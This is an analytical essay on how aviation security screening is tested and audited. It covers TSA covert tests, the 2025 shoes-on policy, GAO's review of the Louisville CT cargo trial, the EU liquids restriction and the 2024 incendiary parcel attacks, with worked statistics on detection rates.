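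The drop from 95% in 2015 to 80% in 2017 doesn't establish that screening improved, because the public doesn't know how many tests the auditors ran in 2017 or whether the items were as hard to find. The figures also don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed, since testers may choose scenarios they expect to be difficult. But 67 failures in 70 tests are enough to show that something is badly wrong. If those tests were a random sample, the true failure rate would be between about 88% and 98%.

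In June 2019 the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that it had run four covert tests of TSA operations since 2014 and that the tests continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems".

### Shoes and the 2025 audit

On July 8, 2025, DHS ended the general rule that passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints. TSA had introduced the rule several years after a man tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight in December 2001. DHS argued that new technology and layered security would maintain standards, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the change and said the department was "fully confident" in screening without the rule, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*.

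Seven weeks later, on August 26, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem a Seven-Day Letter, a rare form of urgent warning, about a finding from covert tests. The finding is classified, but press reports say the tests showed that some body scanners cannot screen shoes, so the new policy had created a vulnerability. Accounts differ on how many scanners this affects. The Daily Beast, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, wrote "most". Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, referred to "certain" scanners in a letter to TSA published in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*.

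This gap could open without any change to the scanners. When passengers had to take their shoes off, the shoes went through the X-ray machine, so it mattered much less whether the body scanner could examine them. Once the rule ended, a body scanner could still meet its standard but leave shoes unchecked. Certification covers one type of machine at a time, so it can easily miss the effect of a new procedure elsewhere in the checkpoint. Passengers in TSA's expedited PreCheck lanes already kept their shoes on, so the exposure was not entirely new, but TSA had vetted those passengers and considered them low risk.

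According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, a DHS memo of September 18 then restricted access to the finding to 13 people: three members of Congress, two of the Inspector General's staff, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. The list left out TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his office could work with TSA. In February 2026, he told TSA that she had not done so.

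The final report, still classified, came out on November 1, 2025. DHS and TSA had 90 days, until January 30, 2026, to say whether they agreed with its recommendations and what they would do, and they missed the deadline. Noem had told Congress under oath that the department had already implemented all the recommendations. On March 4, Cuffari wrote to TSA that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

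According to Duckworth's letter, TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it. That is hard to reconcile with a restriction that shut out TSA's leaders. Perhaps the restriction covered only the Top Secret finding and not the whole report. The Daily Beast, citing the Journal, reported that a DHS spokesperson denied that Noem had ignored the findings.

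In April 2026, Duckworth demanded that TSA bring back the shoe rule until it had fixed the problem and the Inspector General had tested the fix. In September 2026, CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* reported that passengers could still keep their shoes on, and that TSA's administrator defended the agency's layers of security and new technology. Relying on layers is reasonable if another layer reliably catches what the scanner misses in shoes. Another covert test would be the natural way to show which layer does.

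Some secrecy is justified because a published weakness helps attackers until somebody fixes it, but that doesn't justify withholding it from the people responsible for the fix. An inspector general's independence also has legal limits. In a letter about a wider dispute over records, the DHS Office of Inspector General acknowledged that the Secretary may restrict its access or end a project in sensitive security matters.

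### How TSA chooses its own tests

TSA also runs covert tests, many more than the Inspector General does. In April 2019, GAO published an audit of these tests based on test data, interviews and 26 tests that its staff watched at five airports. Two TSA offices were running tests at the time. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the equipment and the procedures, while Security Operations tested only whether officers followed the existing procedures.

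Inspection based its test scenarios on current intelligence and used only those in which the attack would cause loss of life. This ties the tests to the security objective more closely than a list of items would. It picked airports at random within chosen size groups and employed statisticians. For one scenario, it ran 280 tests of whether certain explosive devices in carry-on bags could get past checkpoints at larger airports. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at most about six percentage points, or somewhat more if results at the same airport tend to be similar. Spreading the 280 tests over ten scenarios could have raised the margin for each to about 19 points.

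Security Operations chose its test scenarios mainly by professional judgement about which procedures officers tended to get wrong, and did not use TSA's formal risk assessments or classified intelligence. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving dedicated PreCheck lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in fiscal year 2017 tested such a lane. Its managers reasonably wanted to cover the full range of procedures, but tests built from the procedures can only show whether officers follow them and will not reveal a threat that the procedures leave out.

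The form for recording failures had a similar limit. Testers had to choose one of three root causes: the officer did not know what to do, did it incorrectly, or did not treat it as important enough. All three are about the officer, so none fits a scanner that cannot detect the item or a rule that doesn't mention it. Testers told GAO that they chose one of the three by default after ruling out the others. In 2020 TSA replaced the form with a list of causes based on current screening procedures. The new list may still have no place for a gap in the procedures themselves.

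### Tests that officers could recognise

Many of the tests were also not very covert. Airport staff ran most of them, and teams from headquarters repeated some of the scenarios as a check. GAO compared the two sets of results using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in every six-month period, and the difference exceeded TSA's limit for reliable data. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the limit.

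Officers passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of those run from headquarters. GAO's staff saw some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, as he usually did. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. TSA nevertheless sent the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

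The test items also varied, because about 80 local teams assembled their own, following written instructions and using standard kits and goods they bought. TSA officials acknowledged that the differences could make an item easier or harder to find. The standard kits were training kits, which Security Operations used because every airport had them. If these kits resembled the one in Boston, some body scanner tests may have used simulants that TSA never meant for body scanners.

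### Whether TSA fixed what the tests found

Covert tests have led to changes in screening procedures. In early 2016, TSA combined results from several testing programmes, including the Inspector General's, and found that X-ray operators had trouble interpreting certain kinds of object in carry-on bags. It then tried having passengers take larger electronics out of their bags to give officers a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA had introduced the procedure nationwide by September 2018. The fix changed neither the scanner nor the list of threats, and TSA might not have found it by studying certification results.

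Other weaknesses stayed open for a long time. In 2015 TSA set up a process to assign each one to an office and track it until it was closed. Inspection submitted nine weaknesses found through covert tests, three of them directly about checkpoint or checked baggage screening. By September 2018 TSA had closed only one, after two years, because an office had changed its policy in response to interim findings. The other eight had been in progress for four months to two and a half years, and three of them had waited four months or more for an office to take charge. TSA said that some fixes needed new technology or several offices, and that it had put interim measures in place for some weaknesses. GAO pointed out that the process had no deadlines.

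GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) concluded that TSA could deal better with weaknesses that covert tests revealed. In June 2019, the opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing described urgent warnings from independent auditors as "languishing for years".

TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO now lists them as implemented. TSA's review found that its earlier test results were not reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it replaced them in that analysis with results from a programme called Index Testing, which uses specially trained teams, standard test items and a nationally representative sample of airports. New rules require TSA to put an office in charge of each weakness within 60 days, review progress every quarter and raise missed deadlines with senior leaders.

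These rules are better, but GAO closed the recommendations based on new documents and the first results, not on evidence that TSA had fixed the weaknesses. The rules also work only if TSA's managers can see the findings. The 2025 audit came from outside TSA, and when Cuffari wrote in March 2026, more than six months after his urgent letter, he still had no formal reply.

### Threats that testers do not think of

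Better sampling and real secrecy would make a detection rate more accurate, but only for the items chosen for testing. Inspection bases its test scenarios on intelligence, and the people who write the detection standards also rely on it in part. If intelligence agencies haven't noticed a threat, it may be missing from both the tests and the standards. A checkpoint could then do well in certification and in covert tests and still be vulnerable to that threat.

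Inspection's officials also told GAO that they generally avoid testing weaknesses they already understand well. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it means that their results are not an average over all the ways an attack could happen, and a known weakness can go unmeasured for years. They sometimes retest a weakness after TSA has closed it. Doing this every time would give much better evidence that it has been fixed than a status of "closed" does.

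One way to widen the search is to let some testers choose items by the harm they could cause, without first seeing the list of threats. The Boston case shows that a laboratory would have to establish beforehand how each test item appears to the scanner, and staff would have to record every missed alarm as a result that needs explaining. Otherwise, when a scanner unexpectedly misses an item, people will again argue about whether the test was valid.

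## The US field test of CT scanners for small parcels

When TSA field-tested a CT scanner on air cargo parcels from January 2020 to April 2021, it did not measure the scanner's probability of detecting explosives. It relied on a test kit that checks the scanner's images. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021), an audit that covers the trial, found that no independent party had shown that a good result from the kit meant the scanner could still detect explosives.

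### The trial in Louisville

A 2018 law required TSA to run a pilot of CT for air cargo. Officials said they had no extra money for the pilot, so they adapted a field assessment they had already planned. TSA fitted a CT scanner into a conveyor line at a United Parcel Service sorting centre in Louisville, Kentucky, where it inspected 1,000 to 4,000 parcels a day. Staff handled alarms much as they do for checked bags, looking at the image first and opening the parcel only if necessary. GAO refers to the software only as an algorithm, so it is unclear whether the software used machine learning.

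The scanner had already passed certification at the Transportation Security Laboratory, where staff test with live explosives. After further factory testing, TSA lists a scanner as "approved" and gives it 36 months to pass a field assessment and become "qualified". Air carriers may use either kind, though TSA encourages them to choose qualified ones. An approved scanner can therefore screen real cargo for up to three years before TSA confirms that it works as well outside the laboratory.

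### What the test kit measures

DHS told GAO that testing with live explosives in the field "carries too much risk". A sorting centre is full of workers and vehicles, and a real sample would share conveyors with customers' parcels and could get lost. GAO reported in a follow-up to its 2019 audit that TSA cannot use simulants to test its screening equipment either, but did not explain why.

That leaves indirect measurement. A US national standard from 2011 describes eight tests of image quality for CT security scanners. The tester scans objects of known size and composition and compares the image with those values. According to DHS's reply, printed in GAO's *Air Cargo Security*, the tests check, among other things, whether the scanner measures an object's length and effective atomic number correctly, how much noise there is, whether uniform material looks uniform, and whether streaks appear.

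The kit in Louisville came from the scanner's manufacturer. It ran two of the eight tests automatically and showed the result as a green, yellow or red light. According to DHS, staff must run such kits at least once every 24 hours and after maintenance, and each manufacturer chooses the measurements most sensitive to change in its own design. Choosing measurements this way is sensible for a quick daily check, but it lets the company that sells the scanner decide which faults the check can reveal.

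### From a good image to a detected explosive

A scanner of this type had detected live explosives in the laboratory. TSA reasoned that if the scanner in Louisville produced equally good images, it should estimate density and atomic number equally well, and the same software should then flag the same explosives. This reasoning also assumes that customers' parcels are no harder to see into than the laboratory's test items.

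Officials at the Transportation Security Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helped develop the 2011 standard, told GAO that one purpose of the standard was to check detection in the field without explosives. But they said that whoever runs the tests has to link them to laboratory results with live explosives. That means confirming that the image measurements correlate closely with detection, that they capture the ways a scanner can deteriorate, and that the acceptable ranges are numerical.

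The invented explosive L from the detection window example has a density of 45, and the scanner flags readings between 40 and 50. Suppose L's readings are spread evenly over that range, so the scanner always flags it. If a worn part then makes every density reading 3 units too high, L's readings will run from 43 to 53, and the scanner will miss the 30% above 50.

A kit would still show green if it measured only noise and object length, or if it measured density but its manufacturer had set the yellow light to come on at 4 units. The false alarm rate might not change either. If harmless objects were spread evenly across the map, as many would drift into the window as out of it.

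This kind of kit cannot test the assumption about parcels, because it measures the same objects every day. Air cargo includes car parts, medical supplies and fresh produce, and TSA told GAO that cargo and checked baggage have different operating environments.

### What GAO found

GAO compared the trial with five key practices for designing and evaluating a programme. TSA fully met two of them.

| Practice | GAO's finding | Main reason |
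| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarify the goals | Met | TSA set goals and measures for detection, security, sustainment and safety |
| Ask useful evaluation questions | Met | TSA had a question for each goal |
| Choose a suitable approach | Partly met | The approach left out detection in the field |
| Collect the relevant data | Partly met | TSA had no validated substitute for live explosives and no figures from the kit |
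| Analyse the data so that the conclusions are valid | Partly met | Some measures had no threshold, and TSA did not calculate statistical confidence |

TSA had neither validated the kit independently nor collected the measurements behind the coloured lights. TSA officials said they saw no need to, because the manufacturer sets the tests and the acceptable results, and the Transportation Security Laboratory certifies the kit's performance. But laboratory officials told GAO that they do not evaluate or certify these kits, that each manufacturer develops its own, and that some may be better than others at detecting deterioration.

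If the laboratory's account is right, TSA was relying on a check that nobody had made. An auditor could have found this out early by asking for the kit's certificate.

DHS replied that it had compared image measurements from the field scanner with those from the certified scanner and established that they were equal. It cited the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of readings below each value in two sets and finds the largest difference. GAO answered that, despite several discussions, TSA had given it no evidence of collecting such measurements.

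The statistical claim is also too strong, because failing to find a difference between two scanners does not prove that they are equal, especially with few readings. With 20 readings from each scanner, 30% of one set and 70% of the other could fall below the same value, and this test would still find no significant difference at the usual 5% level. To support a claim of equality, TSA would have to decide in advance how large a difference would affect detection and then show that the real difference was smaller.

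### False alarms as a warning

TSA measured how often the scanner flagged parcels. Officials told GAO that the false alarm rate had varied from half to twice the required rate, and that they did not consider this a significant deviation. They had set no limit on the rate in the field because they expected it to differ from site to site.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide range. If the required rate were 5% (an invented figure) and the scanner inspected 1,000 harmless parcels on a quiet day, that day's rate would usually fall between about 3.6% and 6.4% by chance alone. Rates of 2.5% or 10% would be far outside that range. Batches of similar parcels from one sender would add some variation, but something about the parcels or the scanner probably changed.

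GAO suggested one way to investigate, which is to plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows the probability of detection against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The laboratory can measure it with live explosives. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of threats at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the scores of threats and harmless parcels follow bell curves of equal width.

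| What happened (invented figures) | False alarm rate | Probability of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original settings | 5% | 90% |
| A changed setting raised the threshold | 2.5% | 83% |
| A changed setting lowered the threshold | 10% | 95% |
| Parcels now hold fewer goods that resemble explosives | 2.5% | 90% |

In the second and fourth rows, staff at the sorting centre would see the same fall in false alarms. They would probably welcome it, even though in one of the two cases the scanner had become worse at detecting explosives. The curve helps only after someone has found out whether the scanner or the parcels changed.

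TSA objected that a fixed limit would be an "arbitrary constraint" that suited only one way of running a sorting centre. It pointed out that the share of parcels cleared at each stage also depends on things like the number and skill of the operators. That is a fair point about the later stages, but the software raises its alarms before any operator sees the image, so its alarm rate gives some information about the scanner.

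### How many detections prove a detection rate

Suppose a scanner detects a certain kind of threat with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n detections in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 90%, a tester needs a run that a scanner below 90% would achieve less than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The tester therefore needs 29 detections in a row. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, the tester needs 59, rounded up from 58.4 by the same calculation. If the scanner misses once, the test has to be longer.

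| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Attempts with no misses | Attempts with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimums, and a good scanner can easily fail a test that short. A scanner that detects 95% of threats has only a 23% chance of detecting 29 in a row, so a fair test of a 90% requirement would use more attempts and allow some misses. The attempts also have to vary as real parcels do, because scanning one sample in one box 29 times is closer to a single test than to 29.

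None of this provides information about a type of threat that was not in the test. For that type, n is 0 and p⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, so the result is compatible with any detection rate from zero to 100%. Before it drifted, the scanner in the invented window would detect L in all 59 attempts and still miss U, the unlisted explosive, every time. A physicist might argue that an untested material will raise an alarm because its density and atomic number fall within the window. That could be a good argument, but it depends on measurements of the new material, and more detections of L wouldn't strengthen it.

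The Louisville trial did not test detection with explosives. If staff ran the kit once a day for all 16 months and it always showed green, TSA would have about 480 successful image checks, but these would not measure how often the scanner detects explosives.

### The four recommendations

DHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations but asked GAO to close three of them immediately, arguing that TSA's existing or planned work was enough. GAO refused. The recommendations page for GAO's *Air Cargo Security* lists all four as open, with the latest update dated February 2023.

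| Recommendation | Latest recorded progress |
| --- | --- |
| TSA and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) should document how they share data on the risks of inbound air cargo | February 2023: the agencies had identified useful data and were drafting a memorandum |
| Before qualifying this scanner, TSA should verify as far as practicable that detection in the field matches the laboratory | November 2021: TSA had done more image analysis and planned to use a new, independent kit |
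| In future field assessments, TSA should verify detection independently, with live explosives or a validated alternative | November 2022: TSA was developing the independent kit for checked baggage and planned to use it on cargo scanners too |
| TSA should calculate errors, set thresholds and work out the statistical confidence of its results | November 2022: TSA was working on standard methods, after a 2021 report that used statistics much more but not throughout |

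A kit from an independent developer would remove the manufacturer's influence over the test. TSA would still have to show that the kit's readings track how well scanners detect live explosives. The page does not record whether TSA has since qualified the scanner.

The recommendation on sharing data concerns the shipment records that airlines send to CBP before loading US-bound cargo. CBP's system applies targeting rules and other risk tools to these records. From a random sample, GAO estimated that the system selected 0.42% of shipments in 2019 for manual review, or about 690,000 out of 164 million. Nearly two-thirds of those had no link to an active rule or tool. CBP officials said this could happen when an airline had later supplied missing information. CBP had the overall trends in these records, but the TSA branch that assesses cargo risk was not receiving information on those trends.

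### Scanners already in use at airports

TSA has the same difficulty with scanners it has already installed at airports. In the 2015 and 2016 retests, some trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners fell below their requirements. GAO then recommended that TSA develop and carry out a process for checking equipment in use.

TSA issued a policy in 2020 and strengthened it in December 2023. The policy now calls for a review of each technology every two to three years, although managers can change the interval if they document their reasons and get approval. GAO closed the recommendation to develop a process. A fault that the daily checks miss will go unnoticed for 12 to 18 months on average, if it is equally likely to begin at any time between reviews.

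These reviews also measure detection only indirectly, through the performance of the components it depends on, so TSA still has to show how those results relate to detection. GAO credited TSA with "notable progress", particularly for using the national image-quality standard on checked-baggage scanners. But after reading the reports TSA had supplied by October 2023, GAO still doubted that the reviews collected enough data, and it found no specific plans for testing detection by body scanners and CT systems.

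In February 2026 TSA told GAO that it had carried out one plan to test the image quality of body scanners and another to measure deterioration in CT scanners. TSA promised to send the results, which GAO had not yet assessed. GAO lists the recommendation to carry out the process as partially addressed.

### Europe's limit on liquids

In 2024 the European Commission also had reason to doubt the performance of CT scanners in use, so it limited what passengers could send through them. The scanners meet a European standard called C3 and examine cabin bags with liquids and laptops still inside. Airports that installed them could drop the usual 100 ml limit on liquid containers.

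In April 2024 the European Commission suspended its approval of one configuration, a specific combination of scanner and detection software. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024), technical information showed that this configuration did not meet the required performance on liquids. Airports could keep using it, but only for containers of up to 330 ml. In July the Commission extended the restriction to all C3 configurations approved by then and lowered the limit to 100 ml from 1 September.

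The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) gives the reason. Technical information, validated by ECAC's member states and laboratories, had shown that the existing configurations needed revision to improve their performance. The Commission described the limit as precautionary, and Agence Europe's *European Commission applies temporary restrictions on liquid screening at certain EU airports* (2024) reports that it was not a response to any new threat.

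The regulation allowed the Commission to lift the limit for a revised configuration once ECAC's test reports showed that it met the standard. ECAC confirmed in a letter to the manufacturer Smiths Detection that certain configurations met the standard and could screen containers of up to 2 litres. The EU decided in July 2025 to lift the limit for the company's scanners, according to *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025), a statement by ACI EUROPE, the association of European airports. Airports with other manufacturers' scanners had to keep the 100 ml limit and had no date for new tests.

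The change reached passengers slowly. About 700 of the newly approved scanners were in use or being installed in 21 EU countries, according to Bluewin's *EU paves the way for more liquids in airplane hand luggage*. But some airports kept the old limit because they also had older scanners and could not tell passengers in advance which kind they would go through. Shannon Airport in Ireland moved to 2 litres only in September 2026 (Falconer, 2026, *Shannon Airport raises hand luggage liquid limit to 2 litres*).

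TSA's image-quality method might well have missed a problem like the European one, because it compares a scanner in the field with the certified example, which DHS called the "gold standard". The Commission suspended a whole configuration, which suggests that every scanner with that configuration had the fault, including the one that passed certification. If so, comparing a scanner in the field with the certified one would show no difference.

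The two agencies also dealt differently with uncertainty. The Commission restricted every approved C3 scanner until revised versions had passed new tests, while TSA assumed, without confirming it, that the laboratory result would hold in the field. However, the Commission had evidence of poor performance, and GAO reported none for the scanner in Louisville.

ACI EUROPE complained that the EU took three months longer than the UK to recertify the same equipment, and that the European system cannot guarantee consistent testing methods. Its members had paid for the scanners and wanted quick approval. Inconsistent methods would also be a security problem, because a scanner might pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

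The Commission has not published the technical information behind the restriction, and ECAC sent its test reports to member states in confidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell which liquids the scanners handled badly, how far they fell short, or how the problem was discovered. They also can't tell whether the original certification tests missed the fault. If they did, other equipment that passed the same tests may need retesting.

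## The 2024 incendiary parcels in Europe

In July 2024 three parcels from Lithuania caught fire, one each in Germany, Poland and Britain. They held incendiary devices disguised as consumer goods. US detection standards and the Louisville trial dealt with explosives. The fires raise the question of whether anyone had set up the scanners to detect incendiaries, which is more basic than whether scanners work as well in use as in the laboratory.

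### Four parcels from Vilnius

Lithuanian prosecutors say in a statement published by the country's State Security Department (VSD) that a Lithuanian citizen and accomplices sent four parcels from Vilnius on 19 July 2024. Two were addressed to the United Kingdom and went by air with the courier DHL. The other two were addressed to Poland and went by road with the courier DPD.

| Parcel | What happened | Damage alleged in the indictment |
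| --- | --- | --- |
| DHL, to the UK | Caught fire at Leipzig airport on 20 July, shortly before loading | €126,000 |
| DPD, to Poland | Caught fire in a truck in Poland on 21 July | Almost €62,000 |
| DHL, to the UK | Caught fire in a warehouse near Birmingham on 22 July | Almost €400,000 |
| DPD, to Poland | Failed because of a fault, and officers seized it | None |

The damage figures come from *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026), a report by the Baltic news agency BNS on the trial in Vilnius. A DHL security director told the court that the aircraft at Leipzig was due to leave at 5:30 and that the device went off at 5:43. "We were lucky that the plane was late," he said. The parcel was in a container with about 140 others.

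Air Cargo News reported that Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, said a fire in flight would have caused a crash. Nobody can test that judgement, but more than the one delayed flight was at risk. Both DHL parcels had already flown from Vilnius to Leipzig, and the second flew on to Britain before it burned.

Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and the UK investigated together through Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates criminal cases across borders. Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the team identified 22 suspects. The team also traced two "test packages" sent to the United States and Canada, and two more parcels in Amsterdam meant for the same countries, which it suspects were also tests. Neither Eurojust nor the prosecutors described what was in them.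 If they held only permitted goods, passing them at the scanner would have been correct, and only information about the sender or the shipment could have raised suspicion.

### Prosecutions and attribution

Eurojust says the suspects are believed to have acted on behalf of Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The Metropolitan Police's *Counter terrorism detectives identify Russian involvement in cargo fires* says British detectives believe the GRU may have been involved. Moscow has repeatedly denied such accusations, according to Reuters' *Russian couple sentenced for spying in Poland after parcel blast probe* (2026).

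Euronews (2026) reported that five men went on trial in Vilnius in April 2026. All five have pleaded not guilty, and investigators describe them as operatives and intermediaries for organisers who are out of reach in Russia, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). One defendant told the court in August that he admitted everything but had not known he was working for a terrorist group. The court was still reviewing video and audio recordings on 7 October and had set another hearing for a week later (Lrytas' *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* (2026)).

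Another five defendants are on trial in Warsaw. UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe, says all ten deny the terrorism charges and deny knowingly working for Russian intelligence. British police arrested a Romanian man in March 2025 and released him, but he remains under investigation.

Courts have convicted people in other parcel cases. In July 2026 a Polish court convicted a Russian man of taking part in a plot to send a parcel bomb by courier. A German court convicted a Ukrainian man over what appears to be a separate plot, and found that its Russian organisers had meant to use the shipments to look for opportunities for later sabotage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*.

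### What the rules told screeners to find

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, which applied in 2024 and is still in force with amendments, classes "assembled explosive and incendiary devices" as prohibited articles in cargo and mail unless they are carried under the applicable safety rules. Staff must choose the screening method most likely to find prohibited articles in each consignment. If they can't be reasonably sure that it contains none, they must screen it again or reject it.

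The published requirements for equipment are narrower. The regulation requires an explosive detection system (EDS) to raise an alarm at specified quantities of explosive material. It sets a similar requirement for detection dogs, and trace detectors also test for explosives. The Commission sets the detailed performance requirements in a separate, unpublished decision. They may include some incendiary materials, and a few incendiaries might trigger an alarm anyway because their measured properties fall within a range that the equipment treats as explosive.

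The United States has a similar split. Its regulations require airlines to keep unauthorised explosives, incendiaries and other destructive items out of cargo, but the process GAO described for setting explosives standards used a material's blast to measure its danger.

There are therefore two flagging rules, and a site's screening process determines which one applies to a parcel. If a trained person studies every image, the broad legal rule applies, because a person can look for an assembled device whatever it contains. If software clears the parcel without anyone looking at the image, only the machine's rule applies, and the public can't see whether that rule includes incendiaries.

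Inconsistent labels add to the difficulty. Lithuanian prosecutors call the devices "explosive-incendiary", while Eurojust calls them "self-igniting parcels". An agency might conclude that its standards already covered the threat if it filed the case under explosives, but not if it filed it under fire. An auditor should ask for a laboratory's classification of the material and check it against the equipment requirements.

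### What is public about the screening

The best evidence is the DHL director's testimony of 3 August 2026. He accepted that the security measures before the fires had been insufficient. He said that parcels are X-rayed but the devices went unnoticed, and that DHL's rules became stricter afterwards.

BNS described the X-raying in the present tense, so it could be referring to DHL's general practice. dpa-AFX's *Luftfrachtvorfall* says more definitely that these parcels had been X-rayed, but it relies on BNS, so it is not independent confirmation. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, gives another account, in which staff at Leipzig were scanning the container before loading and its contents looked harmless. Both DHL parcels most likely went through an X-ray machine at some point. A scan record for each tracking number would show whether they did.

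Nobody has published what type of scanner was used, what its software did, or whether a person looked at the images. The case therefore provides no evidence that AI software failed, or that any was in use.

Even if staff did X-ray both parcels, two misses reveal little about the detection rate. Suppose each scan had the same probability p of detecting such a device, independently of the other. The chance of missing both would be

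(1 − p)²

which falls below 5% only when p is above about 78%. Two misses are therefore hard to square with a very good detection rate for this kind of device, but fit anything from zero to fairly good. The parcels also left the same city on the same day and were probably packed alike, which makes them closer to one test than two. And the public hears about the devices that burn, while a device that a screener quietly stopped might never make the news.

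No warning from the existing audits reached the public. In September 2024, DHL's managing director in Lithuania said that the company had updated its procedures and complied with them at all times, and that regular audits by aviation security and other authorities confirmed this (Samoškaitė, 2024, *DHL confirms parcels linked to arson attack in Germany sent from Lithuania*). He may well have been right, but an audit of that kind, like TSA's local covert tests, checks only whether staff follow the procedures. Two years later, his colleague testified to a problem with the procedures themselves, saying that the earlier measures had been insufficient.

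### Four explanations

At least four explanations fit what is public, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The machine's rule left incendiaries out | The unpublished equipment requirements and the certification test list include none |
| The rule covered them, but they looked like ordinary goods | The same type of scanner and trained staff fail to pick out a safe replica among ordinary parcels |
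| Nobody screened the parcels properly on that route | There is no scan record for the parcel before its first flight, or only a scan of the whole container |
| A screener made a mistake | Most other screeners flag the parcel when they see the original image |

The first is a specification gap, even though the law names incendiary devices. The second might be a coverage gap, if the images used to train staff or software contained few incendiaries. It might instead be a limit of X-ray imaging that more examples would not overcome.

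An investigator should start with the third explanation because checking it requires only records. DHL's director told the court that the company records where each parcel sits in a container, which is how it traced the fire to its source. It should therefore be able to match parcels to scans. Screening at Vilnius matters more than screening at Leipzig because EU rules generally do not require a second screening at a transfer airport if an approved company has already screened a consignment and protected it since. For the two DPD parcels, the third explanation is close to certain as far as aviation screening goes, because aviation security rules do not cover parcels that travel only by truck.

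If the original images survive, other screeners should review them mixed in with images of ordinary parcels, without knowing which parcel burned, because knowing the outcome makes the device easier to see. If most reviewers flag it, the original screener probably erred, or was tired or short of time, but if hardly any do, it would be unfair to blame that screener.

The replica test could help distinguish between the first two explanations. Officers seized the fourth device intact, and Eurojust says this allowed investigators to analyse it and the damage it could do. Nobody has published how such a device looks on a scanner, and there are good reasons to keep that secret. But an auditor with clearance could ask whether anyone ran the test, and on which machines.

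DHL's changes would be another clue to which explanation is right. If DHL mainly extended X-ray screening to more parcels, it presumably thought that some had not been X-rayed. New guidance on reading images would suggest the second or fourth explanation. DHL told Air Cargo News only that it was implementing "strengthened security measures" across Europe.

More than one explanation could be true. A screener who never saw an incendiary device in training may let one through, and the company's records would count that as human error even though a gap in the training caused it.

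### The printer-cartridge plot of 2010

A category missing from the rules can't explain the best-known earlier case. In October 2010 someone sent two parcels from Yemen to addresses in Chicago, through UPS and FedEx. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen claimed responsibility. Each parcel held a bomb disguised as a printer with its toner cartridge. The explosive was a familiar military one, which any reading of the rules covered.

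The parcels got through any screening at the start of their journeys, and one travelled on passenger aircraft. The authorities stopped them because Saudi intelligence sent a warning that reportedly included tracking numbers. Officials in Dubai found one bomb. Officers at East Midlands Airport in England examined the other parcel and at first found no explosive. They found the bomb only when they searched again, after hearing about the discovery in Dubai.

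The search in England is the more troubling part for an auditor. The officers had one suspect parcel and good reason to think it dangerous, whereas a routine screener sees thousands of parcels, nearly all harmless. That first search suggests that knowing which parcel to examine is not enough if the examination is poor.

In 2024 investigators also had to work backward from incidents that had already happened. The prosecutors say that sharing data and checking links between cases revealed the two test parcels sent to North America and helped them find the two in Amsterdam. Routine screening is not reported to have found any of the eight parcels that Eurojust describes.

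### What changed after each case

The first changes in 2010 restricted particular goods and places. Britain and the United States banned cargo flights from Yemen and Somalia. Britain banned toner cartridges over 500 grams from cabin bags on departing flights, and from air cargo unless they came from a shipper with approved security. The United States banned cartridges over 16 ounces, about 450 grams, from passengers' bags.

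Governments also moved, more slowly, to collect information about cargo before it was loaded. Airlines already had to send US customs details of their cargo, but on long flights the deadline was four hours before landing, when a bomb would already be in the air. In December 2010 CBP and TSA began a trial of an earlier deadline, called Air Cargo Advance Screening. Before loading, the airline or another company in the supply chain sends the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, with a description of the goods, their quantity and their weight. Officials can then ask for more information, require extra screening or order the airline not to load the shipment. The scheme became compulsory in 2018. The EU introduced a similar requirement for express and postal parcels in 2021 and later extended it to other air cargo.

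Advance data helps only on routes where somebody requires it. The EU's scheme covers goods entering from outside the bloc, so it did not apply to a parcel going from Vilnius to Leipzig and on to Britain. Britain did not require safety and security declarations for goods arriving from the EU until January 2025, a change it had planned as part of its post-Brexit border arrangements.

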